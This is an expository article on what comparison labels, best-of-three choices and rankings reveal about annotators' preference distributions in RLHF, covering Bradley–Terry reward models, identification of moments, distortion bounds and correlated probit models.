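# What richer questions to annotators reveal about preferences in AI alignment: two comparisons, best-of-three choices, graded answers and response times

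## Comparison labels, utilities and what it means to identify a preference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI models, mainly the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments of the models' outputs. Usually, a person called an annotator reads a prompt and two responses, then picks the better response. Developers use thousands of these comparison labels to fit a reward model, which gives any response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

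A comparison label records only which response won. An annotator who finds one response slightly better gives the same label as one who finds the other response intolerable, and an even split of labels can come from indifferent annotators or from two camps with strong opposing preferences. Researchers have therefore asked how much a slightly richer answer would add: a second comparison from the same person, a choice among three responses, a report of how strong the preference is, or a record of how long the decision took. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that applies voting theory to AI training, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) conclude that such additions can in principle make many more social objectives achievable than comparisons alone.

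### From labels to a reward model

People can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts this among the main reasons comparison data work so well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes how OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors and had them judge responses to prompts that came mostly from users of its own service. The reward model's dataset covered 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but we cannot tell from that figure alone whether they disagreed because of inattention or real differences in taste.

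Less is public about current practice. In the September 2026 edition, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data and described how they collected it, and the balance between human and AI judgments in the newest models is unknown. Any account of what developers usually do with labels therefore relies on published datasets and on papers that are several years old.

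To turn labels into scores, developers typically take a language model, replace its last layer with one that puts out a single number r(x, y) for prompt x and response y, and fit that number with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives the probability that y beats y′ as

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, because only differences matter. Training searches for the scores that make the observed labels most probable, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss on a label is 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1 and 1.31 when it trails by 1.

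### What the stored label leaves out

That formula includes the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not the annotator who chose between them. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out, the standard model implicitly assumes that all annotators share one underlying preference mechanism, so it does not matter who supplied a label.

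The datasets often match the formula. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers typically keep no annotator identifiers, so the data can hold as little as one bit per person, a single yes or no. A contractor may label hundreds of pairs, but without identifiers each label is treated as if it came from a different person. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models the process formally as drawing an annotator at random from the population for every query and recording that annotator's answer. Two answers are linked when the record shows that they came from the same person, and unlinked otherwise. Standard comparison data consist of unlinked answers.

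PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human preference scores, are exceptions because they let researchers follow individual annotators across prompts. In other datasets, even the level of disagreement is hard to see. For example, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) used one dataset in which most comparisons had one judgment each and only a small subset had several independent judgments. Halpern and colleagues note that when several people do judge the same pair, many developers keep only the majority's verdict.

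Rankings would be a natural source of linked answers, because one person orders all the responses at once. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into all its pairs, six for a ranking of four and 36 for a ranking of nine. Pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated, and when the team shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team therefore kept the pairs from each prompt together in one training step. This stopped the overfitting, but the loss was still a plain average over pairs, so it would have been the same if a different person had compared each pair.

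Reducing rankings to pairwise comparisons can hide differences between populations. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses in the order A, B, C and the other half in the order C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would in a population where all six possible orders are equally common. The full rankings distinguish these populations, but the pairwise comparisons do not. Developers often discard information from scores too, by reducing a pair to "chosen" and "rejected" and dropping the size of the difference, as *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes.

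### Utilities, embeddings and types

Theorists work out what comparison labels can and cannot reveal by modeling how an annotator's preferences produce them. In these models, each annotator has a utility for each response, a number for how good that response is to that annotator. For any two responses, the sign of the difference in utility is the direction of the annotator's preference, and the size of the difference is the preference intensity.

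Nobody can list one person's utilities for every text a language model might write. The theory therefore ties utility to an embedding, a vector of d numbers that represents a prompt together with a response. Write it Φ(x, y). Ge and colleagues assume that utility is linear in the embedding, an assumption that carries much of the weight in their proofs:

u(x, y) = θ · Φ(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_dΦ_d.

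The vector θ is the annotator's preference type. It holds one weight for each coordinate of the embedding, and annotators differ only in θ. Ge and colleagues, whose background is in voting theory, call annotators voters and their preference types voter types. They fix the length of θ at 1 because doubling every weight would not change the order in which an annotator ranks responses.

Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates, brevity and warmth. Real embeddings have many more, and few of them have such a clear meaning. Ana has type (0.8, 0.6), so she likes both brevity and warmth. Ben has type (0.8, −0.6), so he likes brevity as much as Ana does but dislikes warmth. Response y is fairly brief and very warm, with embedding (0.5, 1), and response y′ is very brief and neutral in tone, with embedding (1, 0). Ana's utilities are 1.0 for y and 0.8 for y′, so she prefers y with an intensity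 of 0.2. Ben's are −0.2 and 0.8, so he prefers y′ with an intensity of 1.0.

The type distribution describes how common each type is in the population. If half the annotators resemble Ana and half resemble Ben, the distribution puts a weight of one half on each of two points. Ge and colleagues work with types that spread smoothly over all directions, but two points keep the arithmetic short. Richer questions are meant to uncover the type distribution, because everything about the population's utilities follows from it.

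### How an annotator answers

Utilities are invisible, so the theory also needs a rule that leads from utilities to answers. Two rules recur in the literature.

Under the deterministic rule, the annotator always chooses the response with the higher utility. Ana always picks y and Ben always picks y′, and the fivefold difference in their intensities doesn't affect their answers. Since utility is linear, the answer depends only on the difference q = Φ(x, y) − Φ(x, y′), and the annotator chooses y when θ · q is positive. For the pair above, q is (−0.5, 1). The vector q defines a plane through the origin (in two dimensions, a line), and the label shows which side the annotator's type is on.

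Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the annotator chooses y with probability σ(θ · q). Ana picks y 55% of the time and Ben picks it 27% of the time. An annotator's answers are more consistent when the difference in utility is larger.

Real annotators are often inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person and counted two scores as conflicting when they differed by at least 15 points. The median annotator in PRISM gave conflicting scores on more than half of such pairs, and the median annotator in PluriHarms on roughly a third. Because the prompts were not identical, some of these gaps may reflect real differences between them. Still, rates this high are hard to reconcile with a strictly deterministic rule.

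The Bradley–Terry formula is thus used at two levels, which are easy to confuse. The reward model applies it to a single score that stands for everybody. The theory of diverse annotators applies it to each person's own utility, and the observed frequency is an average over people. The score difference a reward model learns therefore need not equal the average utility difference. In the population of Anas and Bens, y wins about 41% of comparisons against y′, so a reward model fitted to this pair alone would score y 0.37 below y′. The true utility differences, 0.2 and −1.0, average −0.40. The gap is small here, but it grows when some people's preferences are very intense.

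### Identification and estimation

Suppose a café counts how many customers buy tea and how many buy cake, but throws away the receipts. The owner finds that half the customers buy tea and half buy cake. Half might buy both and the rest neither, or half might buy only tea and the other half only cake. Both possibilities give the same totals, so the share of customers who buy both is not identified from the totals, however long the café keeps counting.

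With receipts, the share is identified, since it is 50% in one story and zero in the other, but it still has to be estimated. If the true share is 50%, an estimate from 20 receipts will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, and an estimate from 2,000 receipts by about one. How fast this error shrinks is a question of estimation, which arises only once the share is identified.

Ge and colleagues use the same distinction for preferences. A property of the type distribution is identified from a given kind of question if any two distributions that produce the same answer frequencies for every question of that kind also have the same value of that property. Two populations that differ in the property but produce the same answer frequencies are therefore enough to show that it is not identified. In that case, more data or a better algorithm cannot recover the property without new assumptions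 or a different kind of question. Proving that a property is identified guarantees less in practice than it may seem to, because the proof assumes unlimited annotators and takes the utility model and the answer rule as given. For estimation, Ge and colleagues ask how many annotators are enough to bring the error below a chosen margin ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

### First and second moments

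A full type distribution is a large object, and many purposes need only a summary of it. The summaries in this literature are moments, averages of products of a type's coordinates. In two dimensions, with θ = (θ₁, θ₂) and E for the average over the population, the first moment is the vector

M₁ = (E[θ₁], E[θ₂]),

which is simply the average type. The second moment is a table with two rows and two columns:

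M₂ = [ E[θ₁²], E[θ₁θ₂] ; E[θ₁θ₂], E[θ₂²] ].

For the population of Anas and Bens, M₁ is (0.8, 0). The average annotator likes brevity and has no view on warmth, although nobody in the population is indifferent to warmth. The second moment's entry for warmth is E[θ₂²] = 0.36, which would be zero if people did not care about warmth. Its entry for brevity is 0.64, the square of the average weight 0.8, so the weights on brevity do not vary. The off-diagonal entry E[θ₁θ₂] minus the product of the two averages is the covariance between the two weights. It indicates whether people who care more for brevity also tend to care more for warmth, and it is zero in this population.

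Because utility is linear, the average and variance of a response's utility can be computed from the moments of types. For a response with embedding φ, the population's average utility is M₁ · φ, and the average of the squared utility is φᵀM₂φ (the sum of the entries of M₂, each multiplied by the two matching coordinates of φ). The variance is the second number minus the square of the first. A response that is purely warm, with embedding (0, 1), has an average utility of 0, a variance of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.6, because half the population gains 0.6 from it and half loses 0.6. Higher moments average products of three or more coordinates, and the complete sequence of moments determines the type distribution.

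### Three ways to score a response for everyone

Which moments matter depends on the welfare objective the developer wants to maximise. A welfare objective is a rule that scores a response using the utilities it gives to all annotators. Ge and colleagues discuss three such objectives at length.

Average utility, E[u], is the utilitarian standard and depends only on the first moment. Risk-adjusted welfare is the average minus α times the standard deviation of utility, where α ≥ 0 sets how heavily inequality counts, so it also requires the second moment. Nash welfare is the average of the logarithm of utility, E[log u], which requires all utilities to be positive and ranks responses in the same order as the product of everyone's utilities. Because the logarithm rises steeply near zero, a loss to someone who has little weighs more than an equal gain to someone who has a lot. No finite set of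 moments gives Nash welfare exactly, but a modest number can approximate it when utilities stay within known positive bounds.

Halpern and colleagues distinguish the three with an example in which response y gives every annotator a utility of 2, while response y′ gives half of them 3 and the other half 1.

| Objective | y: everyone gets 2 | y′: half get 3, half get 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 2 | 2 |
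| Average minus one standard deviation (α = 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Nash welfare (mean natural logarithm) | 0.69 | 0.55 |

y and y′ have the same average utility, and the other objectives favour y. A slight change in the utilities would make the objectives conflict. If y′ gave its supporters 3.2, its average would rise to 2.1 and a utilitarian would choose it. Nash welfare would still be higher for y, at 0.69 against 0.58, and so would risk-adjusted welfare for any α above roughly 0.09.

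Nash welfare also depends on where the zero point of utility is set. Adding 10 to every utility in the original example changes the two Nash scores to 2.485 and 2.481, almost a tie, although no annotator would answer any comparison differently. In the linear model, the embedding sets the zero point, because a response whose embedding is all zeros has utility zero for everyone.

In a direct comparison between the original y and y′, the half who would get 3 prefer y′, and the half who would get 1 prefer y by the same amount. So the labels split evenly under both the deterministic rule and Bradley–Terry, just as they would if the two responses were equally good for everyone.

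## What one comparison per annotator reveals and what it hides

An even split of labels can also hide a difference in average utility. Suppose the members of a large population each compare y with y′ once and answer by the Bradley–Terry rule. If everyone is indifferent, y wins 50% of the comparisons. If instead one third prefer y by 4 in utility and two thirds prefer y′ by about 1.05, the first group picks y 98% of the time and the second 26%, so y again wins 50%, even though its average utility is now higher by about 0.63.

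This happens because the logistic function flattens. An annotator's first unit of preference for y raises the chance of choosing it by 23 percentage points, but the fourth adds only three, and further units add almost nothing. If the minority preferred y by 100 instead of 4, the majority's preference for y′ would only have to grow from 1.05 to 1.10 to restore the even split, and y would then be better on average by more than 32. An even split on one pair is therefore compatible with an average advantage of any size for either response.

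The problem would disappear if the probability of each answer were linear in utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe an older voting model in which each person votes for an option with a probability equal to its utility for them. The vote count is then an unbiased estimate of total utility, so with enough voters the best option gets the most votes. Comparison labels lack this property because the logistic function is nonlinear.

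The bend in the logistic curve can even reverse the order of two responses. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) consider a population in which 70% prefer response A to response B by 1, and 30% prefer B by a large amount M. A wins at least 51% of comparisons however large M is, so a reward model fitted to the labels gives A the higher score. With M = 10, A's average advantage is −2.3, but the reward model scores A about 0.05 higher than B.

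Aouad and colleagues also work out whose preferences a standard reward model discounts. Assuming linear utilities and Gaussian embedding differences, they find that the fitted coefficients point in the same direction as a weighted average of the annotators' types, where each annotator's weight is the average variance of that person's answers. The variance is 0.25 when an annotator is equally likely to pick either response, and about 0.02 when the annotator picks the same one 98% of the time. Annotators with strong preferences answer predictably, so they influence the reward model less than their utilities warrant.

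### The average type from many different questions

So far everyone has answered the same question. Ge and colleagues let the question vary from one annotator to the next, and prove that a single comparison per person then identifies the average type of the population. They assume that every type has length 1 and that, for every direction in the embedding space, the developer can find a prompt and two responses whose embeddings differ in that direction. The proof is easiest to follow under the deterministic rule, where only the direction of the difference q matters, so q can have length 1 as well.

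Start with a single annotator of type θ and imagine putting every possible question to that person. Whenever the annotator chooses the first response, write down q, and otherwise write down a vector of zeros. The average of everything on the list is

I(θ) = ∫ 1{θ · q ≥ 0} q dq,

where the integral averages over all directions q, each equally likely, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The vectors that survive fill the half of the sphere centred on θ. For each one that leans to one side of θ, another leans equally far to the opposite side, so the sideways parts cancel. What remains points along θ:

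I(θ) = c_d θ.

The constant c_d depends on the number of dimensions d but is the same for every annotator, because turning θ merely turns the half-sphere with it. Ge and colleagues calculate it as

c_d = Γ(d/2) / (2√π Γ((d + 1)/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. It equals 1/π, or about 0.32, in two dimensions and 1/4 in three, and for large d it is close to 0.4/√d.

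Now average over the population. The left side becomes the average of I(θ), and the right side becomes c_d times the average type M₁. Since everything involved is bounded, one may average over annotators first and over questions second. Averaging over annotators turns the yes-or-no term into Q(q), the share of the population that chooses the first response on question q. This leaves

M₁ = (1/c_d) ∫ Q(q) q dq.

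The right side contains only the share of people who give each answer, so labels that aren't linked to annotators are enough.

We can check this with Ana and Ben, whose types for brevity and warmth are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Both choose the first response when q points within about 53 degrees of pure brevity, and neither does within about 53 degrees of the opposite direction. In all other directions exactly one of them does, so the share choosing the first response is 50%, and contributions from opposite directions cancel. The remaining directions contribute (0.8/π, 0) to the average. Dividing by c₂ = 1/π gives (0.8, 0), the correct average type.

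A developer could estimate M₁ from real answers by drawing q at random for each annotator, adding up the q's for which the annotator picked the first response, and dividing the sum by c_d times the number of annotators. This estimate gives the average utility of any response, even one that no annotator saw. In this model, one comparison per person is therefore enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

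The argument also holds when annotators answer by the Bradley–Terry rule. By the same symmetry, an annotator's expected contribution must still point along θ, and only the constant changes. In two dimensions, with q of length 1, inconsistent answers reduce the constant from about 0.32 to about 0.12. The average type is still identified, but each label carries a weaker signal.

### How different questions bring out intensity

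This result is consistent with the example of the one third and the two thirds, where an even split didn't reveal the average, because it also uses answers to other questions. An annotator who only just prefers y switches sides after a small change to the responses, while one who strongly prefers y′ switches only after a large change. If a developer asks about enough trade-offs, these switching points show up in the population's answers.

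Under the deterministic rule, Ana and Ben split evenly over the earlier pair, in which y was warmer than y′ by 1 and less brief by 0.5, although y′ was better on average. Ana chooses the warmer response as long as it loses less than 0.75 of brevity per unit of added warmth. Ben chooses it only if it gains at least 0.75 of brevity per unit of added warmth. Between these two limits the labels always split evenly, but the responses are equally good on average only at the midpoint, where they are equally brief. In the earlier pair, the loss of 0.5 is closer to Ana's limit than to Ben's, so her preference is weaker than his and y′ has the higher average utility.

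We can infer intensity from switching points in this way only because all types have the same length. If Ben's type were (8, −6), he would switch in the same places, but his utilities would count ten times as much in the average. By fixing the length, Ge and colleagues rule out a population in which some people care more than others about everything. A group with a weak preference on one pair must then have strong preferences on others.

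Aouad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion while letting types differ in length. They instead require the population to be symmetric around its average, so that for everyone who values a response more than average by some amount, someone else values it less by the same amount. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the majority on any pair then favours the response with the higher average utility. Suppose response y has an average utility advantage of t over the other response. If t is zero, the deviations cancel by symmetry and annotators choose y exactly 50% of the time. Raising t raises everyone's probability of choosing y, so y wins more than 50% when t is positive and less when it is negative.

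Their sign estimator therefore chooses a utility function that matches as many labels as possible, instead of fitting the logistic curve to the win rates. With linear utilities and sufficiently varied comparisons, it recovers the direction of the average type, which is enough to rank responses, but not its length. The population split into one third and two thirds is too lopsided to meet the symmetry condition.

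Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on simulated personas calibrated to real users, without imposing symmetry. The angle between the estimated and the true average type fell from 63 degrees with standard reward fitting to 41 degrees with the sign estimator. Disagreement with the population's true average preferences fell from 12% to 8% of comparisons. An error of 41 degrees is still large, and the experiment covered only simulated annotators.

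### Why opposed camps disappear

A simple identity limits what single comparisons can reveal beyond the average type. Swapping the two responses turns q into −q. Everyone who chose the first response before the swap chooses the second one after it, so

Q(q) + Q(−q) = 1.

If half of a population has type θ and the other half has the exact opposite type, −θ, the two halves pick opposite responses on every question, so the labels split 50–50 whatever θ is. The halves might disagree about brevity, with types (1, 0) and (−1, 0), or about warmth, with types (0, 1) and (0, −1). The labels split 50–50 in both cases, as they would if the population's types were spread evenly over all directions.

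However, the differences between these populations matter to the developer. A purely warm response, with embedding (0, 1), has an average utility of zero in all three, but the variance of its utility is 0 when the camps disagree about brevity, 1 when they disagree about warmth, and 0.5 when types spread evenly. A developer who penalises unequal outcomes would want to avoid this response when the camps disagree about warmth, but would have no reason to avoid it when they disagree about brevity. Ge and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that single comparisons do not identify the second moment.

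When two opposed groups of annotators differ in size, single comparisons reveal only the difference between their sizes. Suppose that 60% of annotators have type θ and 40% have type −θ. On every question, the side that θ favours gets 60% of the labels. The same would happen if 20% had type θ and the rest were spread evenly over all directions, because the rest would split evenly on every question. Even with unlimited annotators, one comparison from each could not distinguish a population of two opposed groups from one with a small group and a diverse majority.

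The general rule follows from splitting the type distribution into two parts. Let f(θ) be the density of annotators at type θ. Then

f(θ) = ½[f(θ) + f(−θ)] + ½[f(θ) − f(−θ)].

The first term is the even part, which takes the same value at θ and −θ. Any half of the sphere contains exactly half of it, so it adds 50% to the share on every question. Only the second term, the odd part, makes the share vary from question to question. As q turns, annotators of type θ switch from the second response to the first at the same moment that annotators of type −θ switch the other way, so the overall share changes by the difference between the two groups' sizes.

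Ge and colleagues use spherical harmonics to show that single comparisons preserve all the information in the odd part. These functions do on a sphere what sine waves do on a circle. Each harmonic has a degree, and any product of type coordinates is a sum of harmonics. Suppose a developer weights the share Q(q) by a harmonic and averages over all questions. The result is a known multiple of that harmonic's average in the population, and the multiple is nonzero for odd degrees and zero for even degrees of 2 or more. Single comparisons therefore identify all the odd moments (the first, third, fifth and so on) but generally not the even ones.

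Bradley–Terry noise does not change this. Each annotator's probabilities of choosing y and y′ still sum to one, so two opposed camps of equal size would again produce a 50% split on every comparison. A second answer from each person would distinguish the camps, because a committed member's two answers reflect the same preferences, and unlinked labels don't show which answers came from the same person.

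### When nobody has an opposite

In some populations, single answers can also reveal the even part. Economists have long been interested in the same problem because they often see only one yes-or-no choice from each of many people whose tastes differ. Ichimura and Thompson (1998) and Gautier and Kitamura (2013) studied the case where all types lie in one half of the sphere, in which single answers from all directions identify the whole type distribution.

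The reason is short. Single comparisons identify the difference f(θ) − f(−θ) at every θ. If all types lie in one half of the sphere, then θ and −θ cannot both occur, because they lie in opposite halves. Wherever the difference is positive, it must equal f(θ) itself, and wherever it is negative or zero, f(θ) is zero. Formally,

f(θ) = max(0, f(θ) − f(−θ)).

The developer does not need to know in advance which half of the sphere contains the types. This argument also works under the weaker condition that, apart from a negligible set, no type occurs together with its exact opposite.

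With unlimited answers, the developer could check the weaker condition by integrating |f(θ) − f(−θ)| over the whole sphere. The total is 2 when no one has an opposite and less than 2 otherwise. It is 0 for two opposed camps of equal size and 0.4 for opposed camps of 60% and 40%. The shortfall from 2 measures how many people have a counterpart who cancels their answers, but the developer can't tell from it what those people want.

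Ana and Ben meet the half-sphere condition because both like brevity. Single comparisons would therefore reveal their disagreement about warmth, and with it the second moment of their population. In general, the condition requires some direction in the embedding space that every annotator values at least slightly. Economists can often use price, since few people would rather pay more for the same product. A developer would need a quality of text that every annotator likes. Correct spelling might qualify, but brevity and warmth probably would not, because some users want long answers and others find a friendly tone irritating.

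### What the missing information costs

If labels do not determine average utility, a model trained on them may serve people worse than one trained on their true utilities. Gölz and colleagues measure how much worse. They consider a fixed prompt with a finite list of responses, and each annotator has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. An annotator prefers y to y′ with probability

σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))).

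The parameter β sets how sharply people distinguish between responses. At β = 4.6, someone would choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time.

The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility that any model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model that the method produces. Gölz and colleagues take the worst case over all populations and let the number of labels grow without limit. A distortion of 1 would mean that nothing is lost. With one comparison per annotator and a long list of responses, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

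D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

D(β) is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.34 at β = 4.6 and 5.0 at β = 10, and for large β it is close to β/2.

The proof builds a population much like the one-third and two-thirds split above. A small minority has utility 1 for a special response a and 0 for all others, while the majority has utility 0 for a and a tiny utility for each of the others. If β = 4.6 and that tiny utility is 0.01, a minority of 2.3% makes every pair split evenly. Response a then has an average utility of 0.023, against less than 0.010 for each of the others. Since every label is a fair coin flip, any method can find a only by chance, which is unlikely when the list of responses is long.

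Ge and colleagues' theorem does not apply to this population. The majority is nearly indifferent among all the responses while the minority cares intensely, which violates the equal-length assumption. Gölz and colleagues also place no linear structure on utilities, so answers about one pair of responses need not be informative about another. The two groups agree on the underlying difficulty, but only Ge and colleagues assume enough structure to overcome it.

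One method achieves the lower bound exactly. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) skips the reward model and treats training as a game between two models, each trying to produce responses that annotators prefer to the other's. At equilibrium, the resulting model wins at least half of its comparisons against any permitted rival, including the model with the highest average utility. This limits how far its own average utility U can fall behind the optimum U*. Let L = 1/4 be the slope of the logistic function at zero, and let ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β be its average slope between 0 and β. Gölz and colleagues show that straight lines with these slopes bound every win rate, which gives

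0 ≤ β(L · U − ℓ · U*).

It follows that U*/U is at most L/ℓ, which equals D(β).

RLHF does worse because of how its reward model ranks responses. Halpern and colleagues explain that a Bradley–Terry reward model with unlimited data, if it can assign any score to any response, ranks responses by their Borda scores, which come from a voting rule. A response's Borda score is its chance of being preferred to another response drawn from the same pool as the comparison data, so the ranking depends partly on which other responses are in the pool.

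That dependence matters because developers usually keep the trained model close to a reference model, the version from before this stage of training. In one of Gölz and colleagues' constructions, almost all comparisons involve a popular response c. The reference model hardly ever produces c, so training can only shift probability between two other responses, a and b. Most people mildly like a, and a tiny minority loves b. Because of that minority, b wins slightly more often against c and gets the higher reward. RLHF then moves nearly all the probability to b, even though a has a far higher average utility.

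| Training method | Distortion with no reference model | Distortion when the model must stay near a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per annotator | at least D(β), about β/2 | at least D(β), about β/2 |
| NLHF | D(β) | D(β) |
| RLHF | at least about β for large β, at most D(β)² | can grow exponentially in β |

RLHF's distortion can be unbounded even at a fixed β if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF behaves when the comparison data come from the reference model. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study this case for a version of RLHF that clips rewards. They attribute the exponential loss to a mismatch between the distribution that produced the comparison data and the reference model. In a representative regime, the distortion grows roughly as β times B, where B bounds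 the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities. Without a mismatch, it is proportional to β, the best possible rate up to a constant factor. This is a substantial defence of RLHF, but the lower bound of D(β) still applies to every method that uses one comparison per person.

Asking each person for several comparisons does not automatically lower the bound. Gölz and colleagues extend it to any number of comparisons per person, but only for methods that rarely select a Condorcet loser, a response that loses the majority vote against every other response. RLHF and NLHF are both such methods. The proof changes the earlier population slightly so that a loses every majority vote but still has the highest average utility. To do better, a method would have to look for patterns within each person's answers and choose a response even when the majority rejects it in every pairing.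 Gölz and colleagues leave open whether a little more information could overcome the bound.

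## Choosing the best of three responses, or ranking them

A developer can get linked answers from a single question by showing an annotator three responses to the same prompt. In a best-of-three choice, the annotator picks only the best response. If they pick A, the developer learns that they prefer A to B and A to C, but not which of B and C they prefer. Ranking all three responses provides that preference too.

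Separate comparisons from the same person also give linked answers, and they can concern unrelated prompts. Ge and colleagues prove that two such comparisons per annotator identify the whole type distribution, under the same assumptions as their result for single comparisons. When the two comparisons concern the same three responses, we sometimes learn more from them than from a best-of-three choice and sometimes less. Suppose a consistent annotator compares A with B and then A with C. If the annotator prefers B to A and A to C, the full order must be B, A, C. If the annotator prefers both B and C to A, we know that A comes last but not which response is best.

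| Answer from one annotator | Possible answers | Pairs it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Two comparisons, A with B and A with C | 4 | two, sometimes three |
| Best-of-three choice | 3 | two |
| Ranking of three | 6 | three |

For a whole population, best-of-three choices can be as informative as rankings if the developer also has ordinary comparisons. Anyone who prefers B to C either thinks B is the best of the three or ranks them A, B, C. Therefore

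share ranking A, B, C = share preferring B to C − share choosing B as the best of three.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to work out how common each of the six orders is. The comparisons and the three-way choices can come from different people, as long as people judge B against C the same way whether or not A is also shown. With unlimited data, full rankings would then add nothing, though each ranking still gives more information than a single choice.

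### Near-copies and compromises

Suppose that A, B and C have the same average utility, that people's utilities for them follow a joint normal distribution, and that each annotator picks the response with the highest utility. Every pair then splits 50–50. C wins the three-way choice when the differences C − A and C − B are both positive, and a standard formula for the normal distribution gives the share of people for whom that happens:

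P(C is best) = 1/4 + arcsin(r) / (2π),

where r is the correlation of C − A with C − B across annotators.

If tastes for the three responses are independent and equally varied, r is 0.5, because C's utility appears in both differences. The formula then gives C a one-third chance of winning, as symmetry requires. If A and B are near-copies, anyone who prefers C to A almost always prefers C to B, so r is close to 1. C then wins about half the time, and A and B share the other half.

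| How utilities vary across annotators | r | Share choosing C |
|---|---|---|
| C is always midway between A and B | −1 | 0% |
| Everyone gives C the same utility; A and B vary independently | 0 | 25% |
| All three vary independently and equally | 0.5 | 33% |
| All three vary independently, C with twice the standard deviation | 0.8 | 40% |
| A and B are near-copies; C varies independently | close to 1 | close to 50% |

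Ordinary comparisons would give the same results in all five populations. Three-way choices distinguish a response that leaves everyone indifferent from one that divides people, because a divisive response is more often someone's favourite. They also identify a perfect compromise, which nobody ranks first or last.

Near-copies are common in alignment data. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model tends to concentrate its probability on a few substantive answers, so the responses developers sample for a prompt often differ only in wording, order or length.

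A Bradley–Terry reward model cannot represent any of this. Its usual extension to three responses, which economists call the logit model, gives each response a chance proportional to e raised to its score, so three responses with equal scores each have a one-third chance. More generally, adding a third response never changes the ratio between the chances of the other two, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The economist Gérard Debreu objected to this property in 1960, and a well-known later version of his objection uses buses. Suppose passengers can choose a blue bus, a red bus from company A or a red bus from company B. Half of them prefer red buses to blue ones, and half prefer company A's red buses to company B's. The logit model then implies that two thirds will choose a red bus when all three are available, although only half prefer red to blue.

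Collecting best-of-three choices can do harm if we still use a single reward model. In the near-copies case, people choose C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each. A single reward model fitted to these choices would score C about 0.69 above the others, even though all three have the same average utility. Splitting each choice into "chosen" and "rejected" pairs leads to the same error, since C wins two thirds of its recorded comparisons with A. Full rankings avoid this error because every ranking compares A with C, and each is ranked above the other half the time.

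### Why pairs cannot recover correlations

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study a general version of this example, the correlated probit model. Each of the n items is a prompt with one response, and every annotator has a utility for each item. Across the population, these utilities follow a normal distribution with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. The entry Σᵢⱼ is positive if people who like item i more than average also tend to like item j more than average. The model needs no embedding, but because it assumes normally distributed utilities, it cannot describe a population with two sharply separate camps.

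Under this model, the share of people who prefer item i to item j is

P(i beats j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / sᵢⱼ), where sᵢⱼ² = Σᵢᵢ + Σⱼⱼ − 2Σᵢⱼ.

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and sᵢⱼ is the standard deviation of the utility difference between the two items. A comparison thus reveals only the ratio of the average difference to its standard deviation. A win rate of 69% could come from an average difference of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, or from an average difference of 5 with a standard deviation of 10.

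Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that comparing pairs cannot separate the averages from the spreads, even with many overlapping pairs. For any μ and Σ with three or more items, infinitely many other combinations produce exactly the same win rates. Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. Three items give three win rates, but the two differences between averages and three spreads amount to four unknowns once we ignore the overall scale. With n items, there are n − 2 more unknowns than win rates.

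### How three-way answers recover them

The proof that three-way answers are enough starts with three items, A, B and C. The difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. Standard deviations combine like the lengths of arrows laid end to end, so the standard deviations of the three differences form the sides of a triangle. The correlations between the differences determine its angles.

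The pair frequencies give the ratio of each average difference to its spread. For given ratios, the share of people with a particular order, such as A over B over C, rises steadily with the correlation between the differences A − B and B − C. We can therefore calculate the correlations from the frequencies of the six orders, and the angles of the triangle from the correlations. The angles determine the triangle's shape but not its size, so we know the three spreads only up to a common factor. Multiplying each ratio by its spread gives the average differences up to the same factor.

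To handle more than three items, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues link triples that share a pair. For example, the triples A, B, C and A, B, D share A and B, and the spread between those two must be the same in both triples. This puts the two triples on the same scale, and repeating the step combines all the triples into one consistent set of averages and covariances.

Choices and rankings alone cannot determine the overall scale of utilities or each annotator's baseline. Doubling all utilities changes nobody's answer, and neither does adding a constant to all of one annotator's utilities, even if the constant differs between annotators. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues therefore set each annotator's utilities to sum to zero over the list and the variances to sum to n.

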